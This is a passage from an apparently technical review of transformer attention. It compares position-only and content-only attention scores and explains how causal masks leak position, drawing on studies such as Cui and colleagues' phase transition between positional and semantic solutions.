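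The two networks agree on every possible sequence, so no input can separate them. A researcher would have to intervene inside the network, for instance by removing position from the scores, which would break the positional solution and leave the other unaffected. Moving the marker was enough to tell the solutions apart in the position-3 task from the previous section, but that kind of test is not always available.

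In the solution with content scores, the values and the residual path still carry positional encodings, so the attention is not fully content-only. Without these encodings or a causal mask, the final 2 would get the same output in (1, 3, 2) as in (3, 1, 2), although the right answers are 32 and 12.

### What the trained pair models learned

Shin and Matzinger then trained one-layer models on random sequences of 50 tokens from 10 categories. Each of the 100 possible pairs had a random target number. For each of the three hand-built solutions, they trained a model whose scores could use only the corresponding signal. They also trained four versions of a combined model whose scores could use both signals. Three versions had an extra loss term that pushed the model towards one of the solutions, and the fourth had none.

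The version without the extra term had the lowest error of the four, and Shin and Matzinger report that it combined the easier positional solution with the one based on content scores. The version they pushed towards content scores did much worse than the two they pushed towards positional scores. Content scores were still learnable, because in the separate model whose scores had no access to position, the learned score matrix was a scaled copy of the table of targets.

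The positional solutions show that position-only scores are sufficient for this task, but on Shin and Matzinger's reading, the unrestricted model's scores do depend on content. That reading is fairly weak evidence, because it rests on the learned weights, not on a test in which they removed position or content. The study also gives its comparison as plots of the error, without a table of values.

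It is also unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary transformers. A softmax would normalise the scores at each token, which would in general spoil the solution that computes them from content. Shin and Matzinger suggest fixing this by using the logarithms of the answers as scores, but this requires non-negative answers and roughly the same average answer for every category of the right-hand token. With a softmax, moving the table from the values to the scores therefore adds restrictions.

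### A gate that brings content back

In these hand-built networks, content affects the result only after attention has finished, but a gate can bring it in earlier. Schmidt and Di Gangi (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Position-Based and Content-Based Self-Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models whose attention scores depend only on position, so that they could compute the weights once and store them in specialised hardware. Their best model, rPosNet, computes each score from the position of one token and its distance to the other. This alone lowered translation quality, but they recovered the loss by adding a gate, which multiplies the attention output, coordinate by coordinate, by a vector computed from the receiving token.

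Leaving out a normalisation step, the gated output is

$$\hat{c}_i = g_i \odot \sum_j a_{ij}\, \sigma(v_j), \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_i W_G)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, and $\sigma$ is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GeLU is close to $\sigma(v) = v \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702\,v)$, where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Substituting this gives

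$$\hat{c}_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij}\, \beta_{ij} \odot v_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = g_i \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702\, v_j)$$

The effective weight on token $j$ is therefore $a_{ij}\beta_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ depends only on position and $\beta_{ij}$ depends on the content of both tokens. So the scores meet the definition of position-only attention, but how the model mixes tokens still depends on the words.

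This dependence is weaker than in ordinary attention. Because $\beta_{ij}$ is the product of one factor from token $i$ and one from token $j$, the ratio $\beta_{ij}/\beta_{ik}$ is the same for every receiving token $i$. Within a coordinate, the gate therefore can't weight token $j$ above token $k$ for one receiving word and $k$ above $j$ for another.

On English-to-German translation, Schmidt and Di Gangi scored the models with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The gate raised rPosNet's score by 3.5 points to 48.6. Without a gate, an ordinary transformer scored 47.6 and one with relative positions scored 48.6. Adding a gate improved them by only 2.0 and 0.9 points. We would expect this pattern if the gate mainly supplies content that the attention scores lack. But the gate also adds a matrix of parameters to every layer, and Schmidt and Di Gangi point out that this may explain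 some of the gain in the content-based models. They also lacked the resources to repeat their runs.

The gate helped much less in cross-attention, where the choice of token matters more. Each position in the translation draws on the source sentence, and different words need different source words. When Schmidt and Di Gangi used rPosNet only in cross-attention, COMET fell from 47.6 to 43.8. They suggest that the fixed ratio is part of the reason, though they didn't test this.

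With position-based self-attention, rPosNet matches the transformer, but this doesn't show that translation can be done without content-dependent mixing.

### Replacing a choice with extra layers

Most position-only models have no gate, but they can use depth instead. A simple example is finding the smallest of $n$ numbers, one per token. With content scores, one layer is enough. The score towards a token is $-b$ times its number, for some large constant $b$, so the smallest number gets the most weight. The value is the number itself. For the list 7, 3, 9, 4, 6, 2, 8, 5 and $b = 5$, the output is 2.007.

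Position-only scores can't single out the smallest number, since it could be anywhere. But they can compare numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. In the first layer, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 each combine their own number with the one to their left. The MLP keeps the smaller, which it can do exactly because

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

This leaves 3, 4, 2 and 5. In the second layer, position 4 compares 3 with 4 and position 8 compares 2 with 5. In the third, position 8 compares 3 with 2, which gives the answer, 2. Eight numbers take three layers, and $n$ numbers take about $\log_2 n$. In each layer, position determines which tokens each token attends to, but the number it keeps depends on their content.

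Back de Luca and colleagues point out that the content-based method is only approximate, and that its error depends on the size of the numbers. If every number in the list is ten times smaller, the same layer outputs 0.34 when the true minimum is 0.2. The tournament is exact for numbers of any size, but it needs more layers as the list grows.

Sorting works on the same principle. Positions 1 and 2 read each other's numbers, as do 3 and 4, and the lower position in each pair keeps the smaller number. In the next round, positions 2 and 3 do the same. Repeating these two steps sorts any list in roughly as many rounds as the list has numbers, and which positions are paired never depends on the numbers.

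In these examples, a convenient fixed pattern already exists. In many other computations, where information needs to go depends on the data, and it's less obvious that a position-only model could manage. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that it can, using a standard model of computer clusters called massively parallel computation (MPC). In MPC, $N$ machines each have a local memory of size $s$. In every round, each machine computes something from its own memory, then sends messages to other machines, which it can choose based on its data. It can send or receive at most $s$ per round.

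Position-only attention fixes which positions read from which before the input arrives. The proof works within this constraint by using a Beneš network, a fixed pattern of connections that dates from research on telephone exchanges. The positions are numbered in binary, and at each stage a position connects only to itself and to the position whose number differs from its own in one particular digit. A network of $N$ positions has about $2\log_2 N$ stages, or six for eight positions. Back de Luca and colleagues compare MPC to people who deliver their letters by hand, and the fixed network to a postal service, in which letters pass through a series of sorting stations on set routes. Anything that depends on the data therefore has to come from the local computation at each station. In the transformer, attention provides the routes and the MLPs do the local computation.

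By the theorem, a position-only transformer can approximate any MPC computation of $R$ rounds on $N$ machines to any desired accuracy, using $2R\lceil \log_2 N\rceil$ layers, $N+1$ positions and $2s$ heads per layer. With 1,000 machines, each round takes 20 layers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed in 2024 that MPC can simulate ordinary transformers. Together, the two results imply that a position-only transformer can simulate an ordinary one with $L$ layers and $N$ tokens, provided that the ordinary one's total value width grows more slowly than $N$. The position-only transformer needs on the order of $L \log N$ layers and $N^2$ positions, or roughly a million positions for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. Back de Luca and colleagues attribute the $N^2$ to the method of simulation and think that methods that need fewer positions may exist. They also note that a trained position-only model need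 not imitate an ordinary transformer step by step, since it may solve the task in a completely different way.

The theorem is about what such a network could represent, and it sets no limit on the size of the MLPs. What a network learns in training can fall far short of this. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. According to MPC, 17 of the 19 tasks should be easy, but small ordinary transformers trained from scratch learned only eight of those 17. Position-only transformers would probably fall short of their theoretical limits as well.

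### What depth does to the evidence

Even so, the theorem affects how we interpret a position-only model's success. As the previous section showed, the strength of that evidence depends on $q$, the probability that the restricted model would succeed even if the ordinary model's scores used content. With enough extra layers, a position-only model can in principle do almost anything an ordinary one can, so $q$ may be close to 1. If $q$ is 0.95, success raises the probability that the ordinary model's scores ignore content from 30% to only 31%.

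If the position-only model has no more layers than the ordinary one, it cannot use many of these detours and can fail. Back de Luca and colleagues tested a task in which the model must find the previous occurrence of a symbol, move to the symbol that followed it, and repeat this up to three times. On sequences of 30 symbols, ordinary transformers had almost no error with three layers, while position-only ones generally did worse and needed more layers to come close. A position-only model might therefore succeed at this task with extra layers but would fail at matched depth. Success at matched depth is more informative because it is less likely to come from a long detour.

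If a position-only model solves the task with the same number of layers as the ordinary model, the task has a positional solution at that depth. The ordinary model may still have found a different solution. In the adjacent-pair task, the positional solution and the one that uses content scores both take a single layer, so matching the depth can't show which one the ordinary model uses.

### What width can replace

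Even at matched depth, a position-only model can compensate with greater width. With eight heads, a single position-only layer could copy all eight numbers from the earlier list to one position, where the MLP could find the smallest. More generally, if the width can grow with the input, one position can collect all of it and attention hardly matters.

Altabaa and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang that uniform attention can match ordinary causal attention at the same depth if the numbers have fixed precision. Uniform attention, in which each token gives equal weight to itself and everything before it, is the simplest form of position-only attention. The construction keeps a separate count for every possible query vector, which means $2^{128}$ counts for a vector of just 8 numbers with 16 bits each, so the proof does not show that a practical model could do without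 content scores.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that an exponential cost of this kind is unavoidable for some tasks. Their example is retrieval. The input lists $2^m$ items, one for every possible key of $m$ binary digits, and each item has a value of $+1$ or $-1$. A query at the end names one key, and the model must output its value. A single head with content scores can do this with vectors of length $m + 2$, because the query's dot product with the matching key is larger than with any other. With uniform attention, a transformer with $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers needs a width $d$ of at least

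$$d \ge \frac{2^m}{D\,(p+m)}$$

For $m = 16$, four layers and 16-bit numbers, this comes to 512, against 18 for the content-based head.

The proof works by counting. Because of the causal mask, the items come before the query, so what the model computes at their positions can't depend on it. The query position receives only a set of averages over the items, and these must contain enough information to answer any query. Each average comes from a sum of $2^m$ numbers of $p$ bits, which can take at most $2^{p+m}$ values. A model with $V$ such sums across all its heads and layers can therefore distinguish at most $2^{V(p+m)}$ lists. There are $2^{2^m}$ possible lists, and the model must distinguish them all, because any two give different answers to some query. So $V$ is at least $2^m/(p+m)$, and dividing by the number of layers gives the bound on the width.

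As stated, the theorem covers only equal weights, but position-only models normally learn unequal ones. The counting step fails for unequal weights. For example, if three items each have a value of 0 or 1, an equally weighted sum has only four possible results, because it depends only on how many of the items are 1. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, each of the eight combinations gives a different sum.

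However, the conclusion still holds for any fixed positional weights if the model rounds each weighted sum to $p$ bits, as Altabaa and colleagues assume, and if a larger sum never rounds to a smaller number. They don't state this version, but it follows from a small change to their proof. Consider one coordinate of one head at the query position. The items contribute some number $t$ and the query position contributes $\alpha u$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed weight and $u$ is its own value, so the head outputs $\mathrm{round}(t + \alpha u)$. The list of items matters only through the way this output depends on $u$. There are $2^p$ possible values of $u$, and as $t$ increases, the output for each of them can only rise, at most $2^p - 1$ times. So however finely the weights encode the list in $t$, the query position can distinguish at most $2^{2p}$ cases per coordinate. Putting $2^{2p}$ in place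 of $2^{p+m}$ gives

$$d \ge \frac{2^m}{2pD}$$

In the example above, this is again 512. Position-only attention therefore needs exponentially more width than content attention on this task, whatever weights it learns.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on the task, with up to 64 items in random order. Models with ordinary softmax attention reached 100% accuracy in every run, but those with uniform attention fell to about 55% at 64 items, where guessing gives 50%, even with four layers and a width of 256. The bound can't explain this, because at 64 items and 16 bits the minimum width it sets is below 1. A solution that keeps one count per key would need only 64 counts, so the larger model probably had room for it and failed to learn it. Altabaa and colleagues also allow for this explanation.

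Both versions of the bound depend on the causal mask. Without one, a position-only model of modest width can solve the retrieval task. In the first layer, every item attends to the last position and copies the query's key. Over the next layer or so, the MLPs compare this key with the item's own and set the item's value to zero unless the two match. The last position then averages the values of all the items equally, and the sign of the result is the answer. The width needed grows in proportion to $m$, as long as the numbers are precise enough for one item among $2^m$ to affect the average. So on a task like this, a position-only model of ordinary size can easily compensate if it has no causal mask, as in BERT. It would be much more surprising if a position-only causal language model of that size succeeded.

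## How a content-only model still recovers order

A decoder, which is a transformer with a causal mask, still has information about position after its positional encodings are removed, because the mask lets each token attend to a different number of tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens and the hundredth to a hundred. The result of averaging over $i$ tokens depends on $i$, and later layers can use this dependence when computing their attention scores.

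### Reading position from an average

Suppose all the scores in the first layer are 0, so the attention is uniform. Suppose too that every sequence opens with a special start token whose value is 1, and that every other token's value is 0. The attention output at position $i$ is then

$$\frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{i} = \frac{1}{i}$$

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove by construction that a decoder's first layer can recover absolute position. One coordinate of the embedding is 1 for every token. The keys copy it, so they are all identical and the attention is uniform. Another coordinate is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, and the values copy that one. Position $i$ averages these values over the $i$ tokens it can see, which gives $1/i$. The first four positions therefore receive 1, 0.5,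 0.33 and 0.25, whatever the words are. The MLP can then convert $1/i$ into $i$ or another function of position.

From the second layer on, the scores can depend on position. For example, let the key at position $j$ contain $j$ and $j^2$, and let the query at position $i$ contain $2(i-1)$ and $-1$. The score is

$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \big(j-(i-1)\big)^2$$

The first term is the same for every $j$, so it has no effect on the softmax. The second is largest when $j = i-1$, the previous token. At position 4, the scores for positions 1 to 4 are 5, 8, 9 and 8, and if the model multiplies these scores by 5, position 3 gets 0.99 of the weight. So a decoder without positional encodings can follow a purely positional rule. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove more generally that the later layers can score two tokens by their content plus a function of the distance between them.

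This method becomes less precise later in the sequence. The difference between $1/i$ and $1/(i+1)$ is 0.17 at position 2 but only 0.0001 at position 100.

A decoder can also recover position without a start token, because an average of many different vectors tends to be shorter than an average of a few. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a randomly initialised decoder, the variance of the attention output at position $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. In a bidirectional model, which has no causal mask, the variance is the same at every position.

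*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* points to the similarity between neighbouring vectors as another signal. The averages at positions 4 and 5 share four tokens, so they point in similar directions. If the values are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between positions $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{i/j}$ for $i < j$. This is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, and 0.5 for positions 4 and 16.

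All of these signals require the tokens to differ. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a decoder without positional encodings gives the same output at every position if its input is one token repeated, because the average of identical vectors is that same vector.

A model can know how many tokens came before without knowing their order. With uniform attention, one layer gives the third token an equal mix of the first three, so swapping the first two makes no difference. A second layer averages the first layer's outputs. Ignoring the residual path, the third token's output is then 0.61 of the first token, 0.28 of the second and 0.11 of the third, so swapping the first two changes it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes the same growing influence of early tokens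 in deeper networks, where it counteracts the preference for nearby tokens that rotary encodings introduce.

### Decoders trained without positional encodings

The best-known early evidence comes from Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on a large collection of English text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is effectively choosing between, was 13.10 without position encodings and 13.05 with learned ones, though the best scheme they tried, which penalises distant tokens, reached 12.51. When they trained a bidirectional model to fill in masked words, the perplexity was 147.18 without encodings and 4.06 with them. The causal mask is the obvious explanation for the difference.

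A probe, a small separate network, learned to predict each token's position from its hidden vector. In the decoder without position encodings, the probe did no better than chance in the first layer, but within four layers it could predict positions approximately. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned encodings.

A probe can decode position from a model that doesn't use it, so Haviv and colleagues tested for use by shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen word. The loss on that word rose from about 4 to about 11, and they concluded that the model uses the positional information it has acquired. The result does show that the predictions depend on order, but shuffled text is also very unlike the training data, and the model could track order without using the absolute position that the probe decodes. Kazemnejad and colleagues found some sign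 of this in smaller decoders. The attention patterns of their models without position encodings were most similar to those of models given relative distances, and least similar to those of models given absolute positions or rotary encodings.

Information about position can even be present before training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* compares a token's vector with those of two earlier tokens and scores how often the nearer one's is more similar, where 0.5 is chance. Its decoders had six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and they learned four tasks that require position, such as reversing a string of digits.

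| Similarity score, range over four tasks | Embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Trained | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.76–0.85 |

The pattern was absent in transformers with bidirectional attention. Since it is stronger before training than after, its presence isn't evidence that a model has learned to use it. Training weakened Chi and colleagues' variance signal more. By the last layer, the same score computed from the variance was between 0.43 and 0.85. The study concludes that neither signal is likely to fully explain how these models reach 100% accuracy on such tasks.

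Decoders can recover position from the mask, but they may learn to do so slowly. Gelberg and colleagues trained two models on 16 billion tokens of web text, one with rotary encodings and one without encodings, and the one without had a higher loss throughout. They trace this to the start of training, when the embeddings are small and similar. Attention is then nearly uniform, and the gradients that would train a head to attend to the previous token are weak. They also took a rotary model after 14,000 training steps, removed its encodings and trained it for another 2,000. It matched the loss of the model that had kept its encodings, and its final perplexity was lower than that of a model trained without encodings for all 16,000 steps. A decoder without encodings can therefore implement a better solution than it finds when trained from scratch, and if a content-only decoder falls slightly short,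 slow training may be the reason.

### The softmax denominator in ordinary decoders

The mask also affects models that do have encodings. In a decoder, the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Rotary encodings are meant to let position affect the attention scores only through relative distance. Even if they do, the softmax denominator at position $i$ has $i$ terms, so the attention weight still depends on absolute position. If all the scores are equal, the left-hand neighbour gets a weight of 1/2 at position 2 and 1/100 at position 100.

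Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested this explanation on three models trained with rotary encodings. They measured leakage, the share of variance in the attention scores that absolute position could explain after accounting for any effect of distance. Then they removed the causal mask without retraining (a bidirectional ablation) and measured leakage again.

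| Model | Leakage with mask | Leakage without mask | Share left overall | Share left, averaged by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% | 66% |

The last two columns can't come from the same measurement. The overall share should be a weighted average of the layers' shares, but Mistral's overall share is 12% while its layers range from about 50% to 90%. The size of the mask's contribution is therefore uncertain, though there is better evidence that it contributes. Leakage was concentrated in the first five positions, where the number of terms in the denominator changes fastest in proportion, and removing the mask reduced leakage there by 49% in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen.

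Ruscio and colleagues also define leakage on the scores before the softmax. A layer's denominator can affect only the scores of later layers, so the measure doesn't isolate the denominator as directly as the explanation suggests. Because the weights stayed fixed, some of the fall may reflect how the models respond to unfamiliar conditions. We can learn little from the study about decoders trained without encodings, but it suggests that a causal mask adds absolute position even to models whose encodings are designed to exclude it.

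### Indirect objects without positions

In the task called indirect object identification, a language model should predict "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the prompt to a start token, three names, two of which are the same, and a marker. The model must then give the name that occurs only once. A one-layer transformer with two heads and no MLP reached 100% accuracy. Retrained without positional embeddings, it reached about 70%.

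The mask can't supply order here because only the marker's output matters, and the marker can attend to every token. With a single layer, it attends to the original embeddings, which contain no position, so "John Mary John" and "Mary John John" produce exactly the same prediction. The task doesn't need order either, only the number of times each name occurs, so this is a cleaner test of content than the deeper decoders.

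The 70% is less impressive than it looks, because the network must have got its correct answers by treating particular names differently. If it treated all the names alike, its output for a name would be a linear function of how often that name occurred (0, 1 or 2 times). The output for the name that occurred once would then always fall between those for the absent names and the repeated one, so it could never be the highest. With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the network could have fitted individual combinations.

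Adhikari observes that this model's heads attend mostly to the correct name, and suggests that the model falls back on "purely semantic contextual relationships". But the marker's score towards "John" is the same in every sequence, so it can't depend on whether "John" is repeated. A fixed bias towards one name could also give the correct name more attention on average. Suppose a head attends only to "John" and never to "Mary". When "John" occurs once, it gets all the attention, and when it occurs twice, each copy gets half. Averaged over the two cases, the unrepeated name gets 0.5 and each copy of the repeated name gets 0.25.

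Choosing at random between the two names would give 50%, so the result supports only the modest claim that content takes this network somewhat beyond that. It doesn't show that content is sufficient for the accuracy of the full model, and Adhikari's conclusion that positional embeddings are "not strictly necessary" to learn the task holds only if 70% counts as learning it. Nor does the shortfall show that the task requires position. With an MLP, the network could count each name by uniform attention and then compute

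$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1)$$

which is 0, 1 and 0 for counts $c$ of 0, 1 and 2.

Position-only scores would solve the task without an MLP. One head copies the first two names and the other subtracts the third, so "John Mary John" gives John + Mary − John, which leaves Mary.

### What a clean content-only test requires

The two restrictions are therefore asymmetric. Position-only attention keeps content out of the scores, although the values still carry it. In a content-only decoder, the mask still provides information about position, and with several layers the scores may depend on that information. The success of such a model doesn't yet show that content in the scores is sufficient.

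The surest way to deny a content-only model access to order, whatever its depth, is to train it with a bidirectional mask. This suits tasks such as classification or filling in masked words, but not ordinary next-token prediction, where a token could attend to the answer. Haviv and colleagues trained a masked language model this way using content alone, and it performed badly.

If the task needs a causal mask, one can shuffle the context separately for each training and test example, as long as this doesn't change the correct answer. The model can still count tokens, but their order no longer gives any information about the answer. Shuffling only at test time is a different experiment, because the model has already learned from ordered input. Another option is to compute every layer's scores from the original embeddings. This keeps position out of the scores, but position can still affect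 the softmax denominator and the values.

A researcher who keeps the causal mask and doesn't shuffle the inputs should check whether a probe can decode position from the hidden vectors at each layer. They should test the probe on tokens it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it may learn which tokens tend to occur where. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* trained its probe on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4. The researcher should also probe an untrained network for comparison, since the mask creates positional differences there too.

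Even if position can be decoded from the hidden vectors, testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Deleting the one direction in those vectors that best predicts position may not be enough. When Ruscio and colleagues did this in Llama-3.2-1B, leakage fell by only 3%, so most of the positional information was elsewhere. A more specific test of the start-token mechanism is to add a second start token at the beginning. With uniform attention, the start tokens' combined share of attention at position 10 becomes 2/10, which is the share position 5 would normally have. A model that relies on this share should treat the tenth token as if it were the fifth. If it doesn't, it may still be getting position from the length of the vectors or from their similarity to their neighbours.

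## Which solution an unrestricted transformer learns

An unrestricted transformer can often represent the solution that a position-only or content-only model finds, but it won't necessarily learn that solution. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The result depends on which solutions exist, the starting point, how steeply the loss falls towards each solution, and the amount of data. Restricting the attention scores removes some solutions and changes how training reaches the others.

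### How one signal can crowd out another

The position-3 task from earlier shows how this can happen. The answer is the third token, which scores $a$ for its position plus $b$ for its marker, and any pair that adds up to 8 solves the task. To see which pair training finds, write $a = k_a u$ and $b = k_b v$. Here $u$ and $v$ are learned weights that start at zero, and $k_a$ and $k_b$ are fixed numbers for how strongly each signal reaches the attention head. The loss is $-\ln w$, where $w$ is the attention weight on the answer. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then

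$$\frac{da}{dt} = k_a^2\,(1-w), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = k_b^2\,(1-w)$$

The two scores therefore grow in the fixed ratio $k_a^2 : k_b^2$. If the two signals are equally strong, the model reaches (4, 4), which is a mixture. Shin and Matzinger's unrestricted model also learned a mixture on adjacent pairs. If the positional signal is three times as strong, the ratio is 9 to 1, and the model reaches a total of 8 at $a = 7.2$ and $b = 0.8$. When the marker moves to the seventh token, this model still puts 0.99 of its attention on the third token.

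A content-only model trained on the same task has only $b$. It takes ten times as long to train, but it reaches $b = 8$ and does just as well. In the ordinary model, $b$ almost stops growing at 0.8 because both derivatives contain the factor $1-w$, which is close to zero once the head has found the answer. The head learns to solve the task by position first, so little error remains to increase $b$. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that it also delays transformers in learning longer dependencies, because local surface patterns dominate the early gradients.

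In this example, every pair with the same total has the same loss, so only the gradients favour one pair over another. In a larger network, the positional and content solutions can be separate minima with different losses, and the amount of data can determine which solution has the lower loss.

### A solvable model with two minima

Cui and colleagues built an attention layer that is simple enough to analyse mathematically but still has both kinds of solution. Each input is a sentence of two tokens, and each token is a vector of $d$ random numbers. The network has to imitate a target that mixes the two tokens using the attention table

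$$T(x) = (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\, x\, q_\star q_\star^\top x^\top\right) + \omega A, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows of $x$ are the two tokens and $q_\star$ is a fixed random vector. The softmax part depends only on content, which Cui and colleagues call semantic. The table $A$ depends only on position, since each token gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.4, whatever they are. The number $\omega$ sets the mix, from pure content at 0 to pure position at 1.

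The network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,(x+p)\, q q^\top (x+p)^\top\right)(x+p)$$

where $p$ holds the positional encodings, all ones for the first token and all minus ones for the second. Training adjusts only the vector $q$. The layer is "tied", meaning that the same $q$ produces both the queries and the keys. The values are the input vectors themselves, and there is no MLP or residual path.

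The network has only one learned vector, $q$, so the signal it uses depends on the direction of $q$. Cui and colleagues found two minima of the training loss. In the positional minimum, $q$ overlaps with the positional encodings but not with $q_\star$. In the semantic minimum, it overlaps with $q_\star$ instead, so the network has learned the target's content rule.

Which minimum is lower depends on the sample complexity $\alpha = n/d$, the number of training examples per dimension. For a wide range of $\omega$, the positional minimum has the lowest training loss below a threshold $\alpha_c$, and the semantic minimum has the lowest above it. In the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together, the switch is abrupt, so Cui and colleagues call it a phase transition. The threshold generally rises with $\omega$, because the content rule becomes weaker and takes more data to detect.

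The main example has $\omega = 0.3$, so the content rule makes up 70% of the target. Even so, when $\alpha$ is below $\alpha_c$, the best available solution doesn't capture that rule at all. A rough explanation is that the positional encodings are the same in every example, so the network mostly has to learn how strongly to use them. To use the content rule, it has to find $q_\star$ in a $d$-dimensional space, which takes a number of examples proportional to $d$.

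The task, the architecture and the best position-only solution are the same on both sides of the threshold. But if training finds the global minimum, the ordinary layer relies on position when data are scarce and on content when they are plentiful. The success of a position-only model therefore can't show which one the ordinary layer relies on.

### A position-only baseline for comparison

Cui and colleagues also trained a purely positional model on the same target. The model computes $Wx$, where $W$ is a table of four learned numbers, so the way it mixes tokens can't depend on their content. They prove that the model learns the average of the target's attention table over all inputs. For $\omega = 0.3$, their formula gives a weight of about 0.57 on the token itself and 0.43 on the other. In the limit they study, any value of $\alpha$ provides enough data to learn four numbers, so the model's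 error is the same for every $\alpha$.

At $\omega = 0.3$ and below $\alpha_c$, this baseline has a lower test error than the attention layer, even though the attention layer uses its own positional solution. This is probably because the attention layer can't isolate position. The same $q$ multiplies both $x$ and $p$, so whenever the network uses the encodings, some random content also enters the scores. Ke and colleagues had raised the same concern about sharing matrices between position and content.

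Above $\alpha_c$, the attention layer's test error falls noticeably, but the layer beats the baseline only above a second threshold, $\alpha_l$. In every setting that Cui and colleagues tried, $\alpha_l$ was at least as high as $\alpha_c$.

| Amount of data | Attention layer's best solution | Lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\alpha_c$ | Positional | Position-only baseline |
| Between $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_l$ | Semantic | Position-only baseline |
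| Above $\alpha_l$ | Semantic | Attention layer |

Between the two thresholds, the ordinary layer's best solution is semantic, even though the position-only model has the lower error. A researcher who compared only the errors might well conclude, wrongly, that the ordinary layer was relying on position and had nothing to gain from content.

The comparison is more informative above $\alpha_l$. No position-only table can have a lower error than the baseline, so an attention layer that does must be using content. The argument is weaker for real transformers because we rarely know that a position-only model is the best possible one. Its error might be higher because the model was too shallow or because training went badly.

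### Where gradient descent ends up

The theory locates the minima but doesn't predict which one a training run will reach. In their main experiments, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent next to the minimum they wanted to study, setting $q$ to the first token's positional encoding for the positional minimum and to $q_\star$ for the semantic one. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 24 random instances of the problem, the results agreed well with the theory. An ordinary training run can't start from $q_\star$, however, because $q_\star$ is what the network is supposed to learn.

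Other runs started randomly and used the optimiser Adam, at $\omega = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 2$. With $d = 100$, they could reach either minimum. With larger $d$, they reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. Training can therefore often miss the solution with the lowest loss, and having more data than $\alpha_c$ requires doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to use content.

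The derivation also assumes, without a full proof, that a certain algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues looked for solutions with a lower training loss and found none, but they didn't rule them out. Their model is much simpler than a transformer, though they tested some extensions in experiments, again starting near the minima. The switch to the semantic solution needed more data when they made the tokens correlated or gave the queries and keys separate weights. Adding a learned value matrix changed little. The transition therefore isn't limited to the simplest version of the model, but nobody has shown that it occurs in the same form in a deep network with MLPs.

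### Counting letters with either signal

Cui and colleagues give a second example that is closer to a real transformer. In the histogram task, the input is a sequence of 15 letters drawn from an alphabet of 15. For each letter in the sequence, the model must output how many times that letter occurs. For the shorter sequence A, B, B, C, A, B, the correct output is 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. The network has a single attention layer followed by an MLP, with learned embeddings for both letters and positions.

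To see how either signal can solve this, take the four letters A, D, D, C, with weights made up for illustration. In the positional solution, each position gives itself a weight of 0.55 and every other position 0.15. In the semantic solution, each letter gives a score of 2 to every copy of itself and 0 to everything else. The attention output then contains the following mixture of letters:

| Letter | Correct count | Shares of A, D, C with position scores | Shares of A, D, C with content scores |
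|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.19, 0.10 |
| D | 2 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.06, 0.88, 0.06 |
| C | 1 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.19, 0.71 |

In both solutions, the letter with the largest share is the one to count, and the MLP only has to convert that share into a count. With position scores, a share of 0.55 means one copy and 0.70 means two. With content scores, the shares are 0.71 and 0.88. Without the extra weight that each position gives itself, the MLP couldn't identify the letter to count, because this network has no residual path.

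Cui and colleagues trained each model on 35,000 sequences, holding at zero the weights that would let content affect the attention scores in the positional model, or position in the semantic one. Averaged over ten runs, the positional model's test accuracy was 99.89% and the semantic model's was 99.90%. The positional model's attention hardly changed from one sequence to another, while in the semantic model identical letters attended more to each other.

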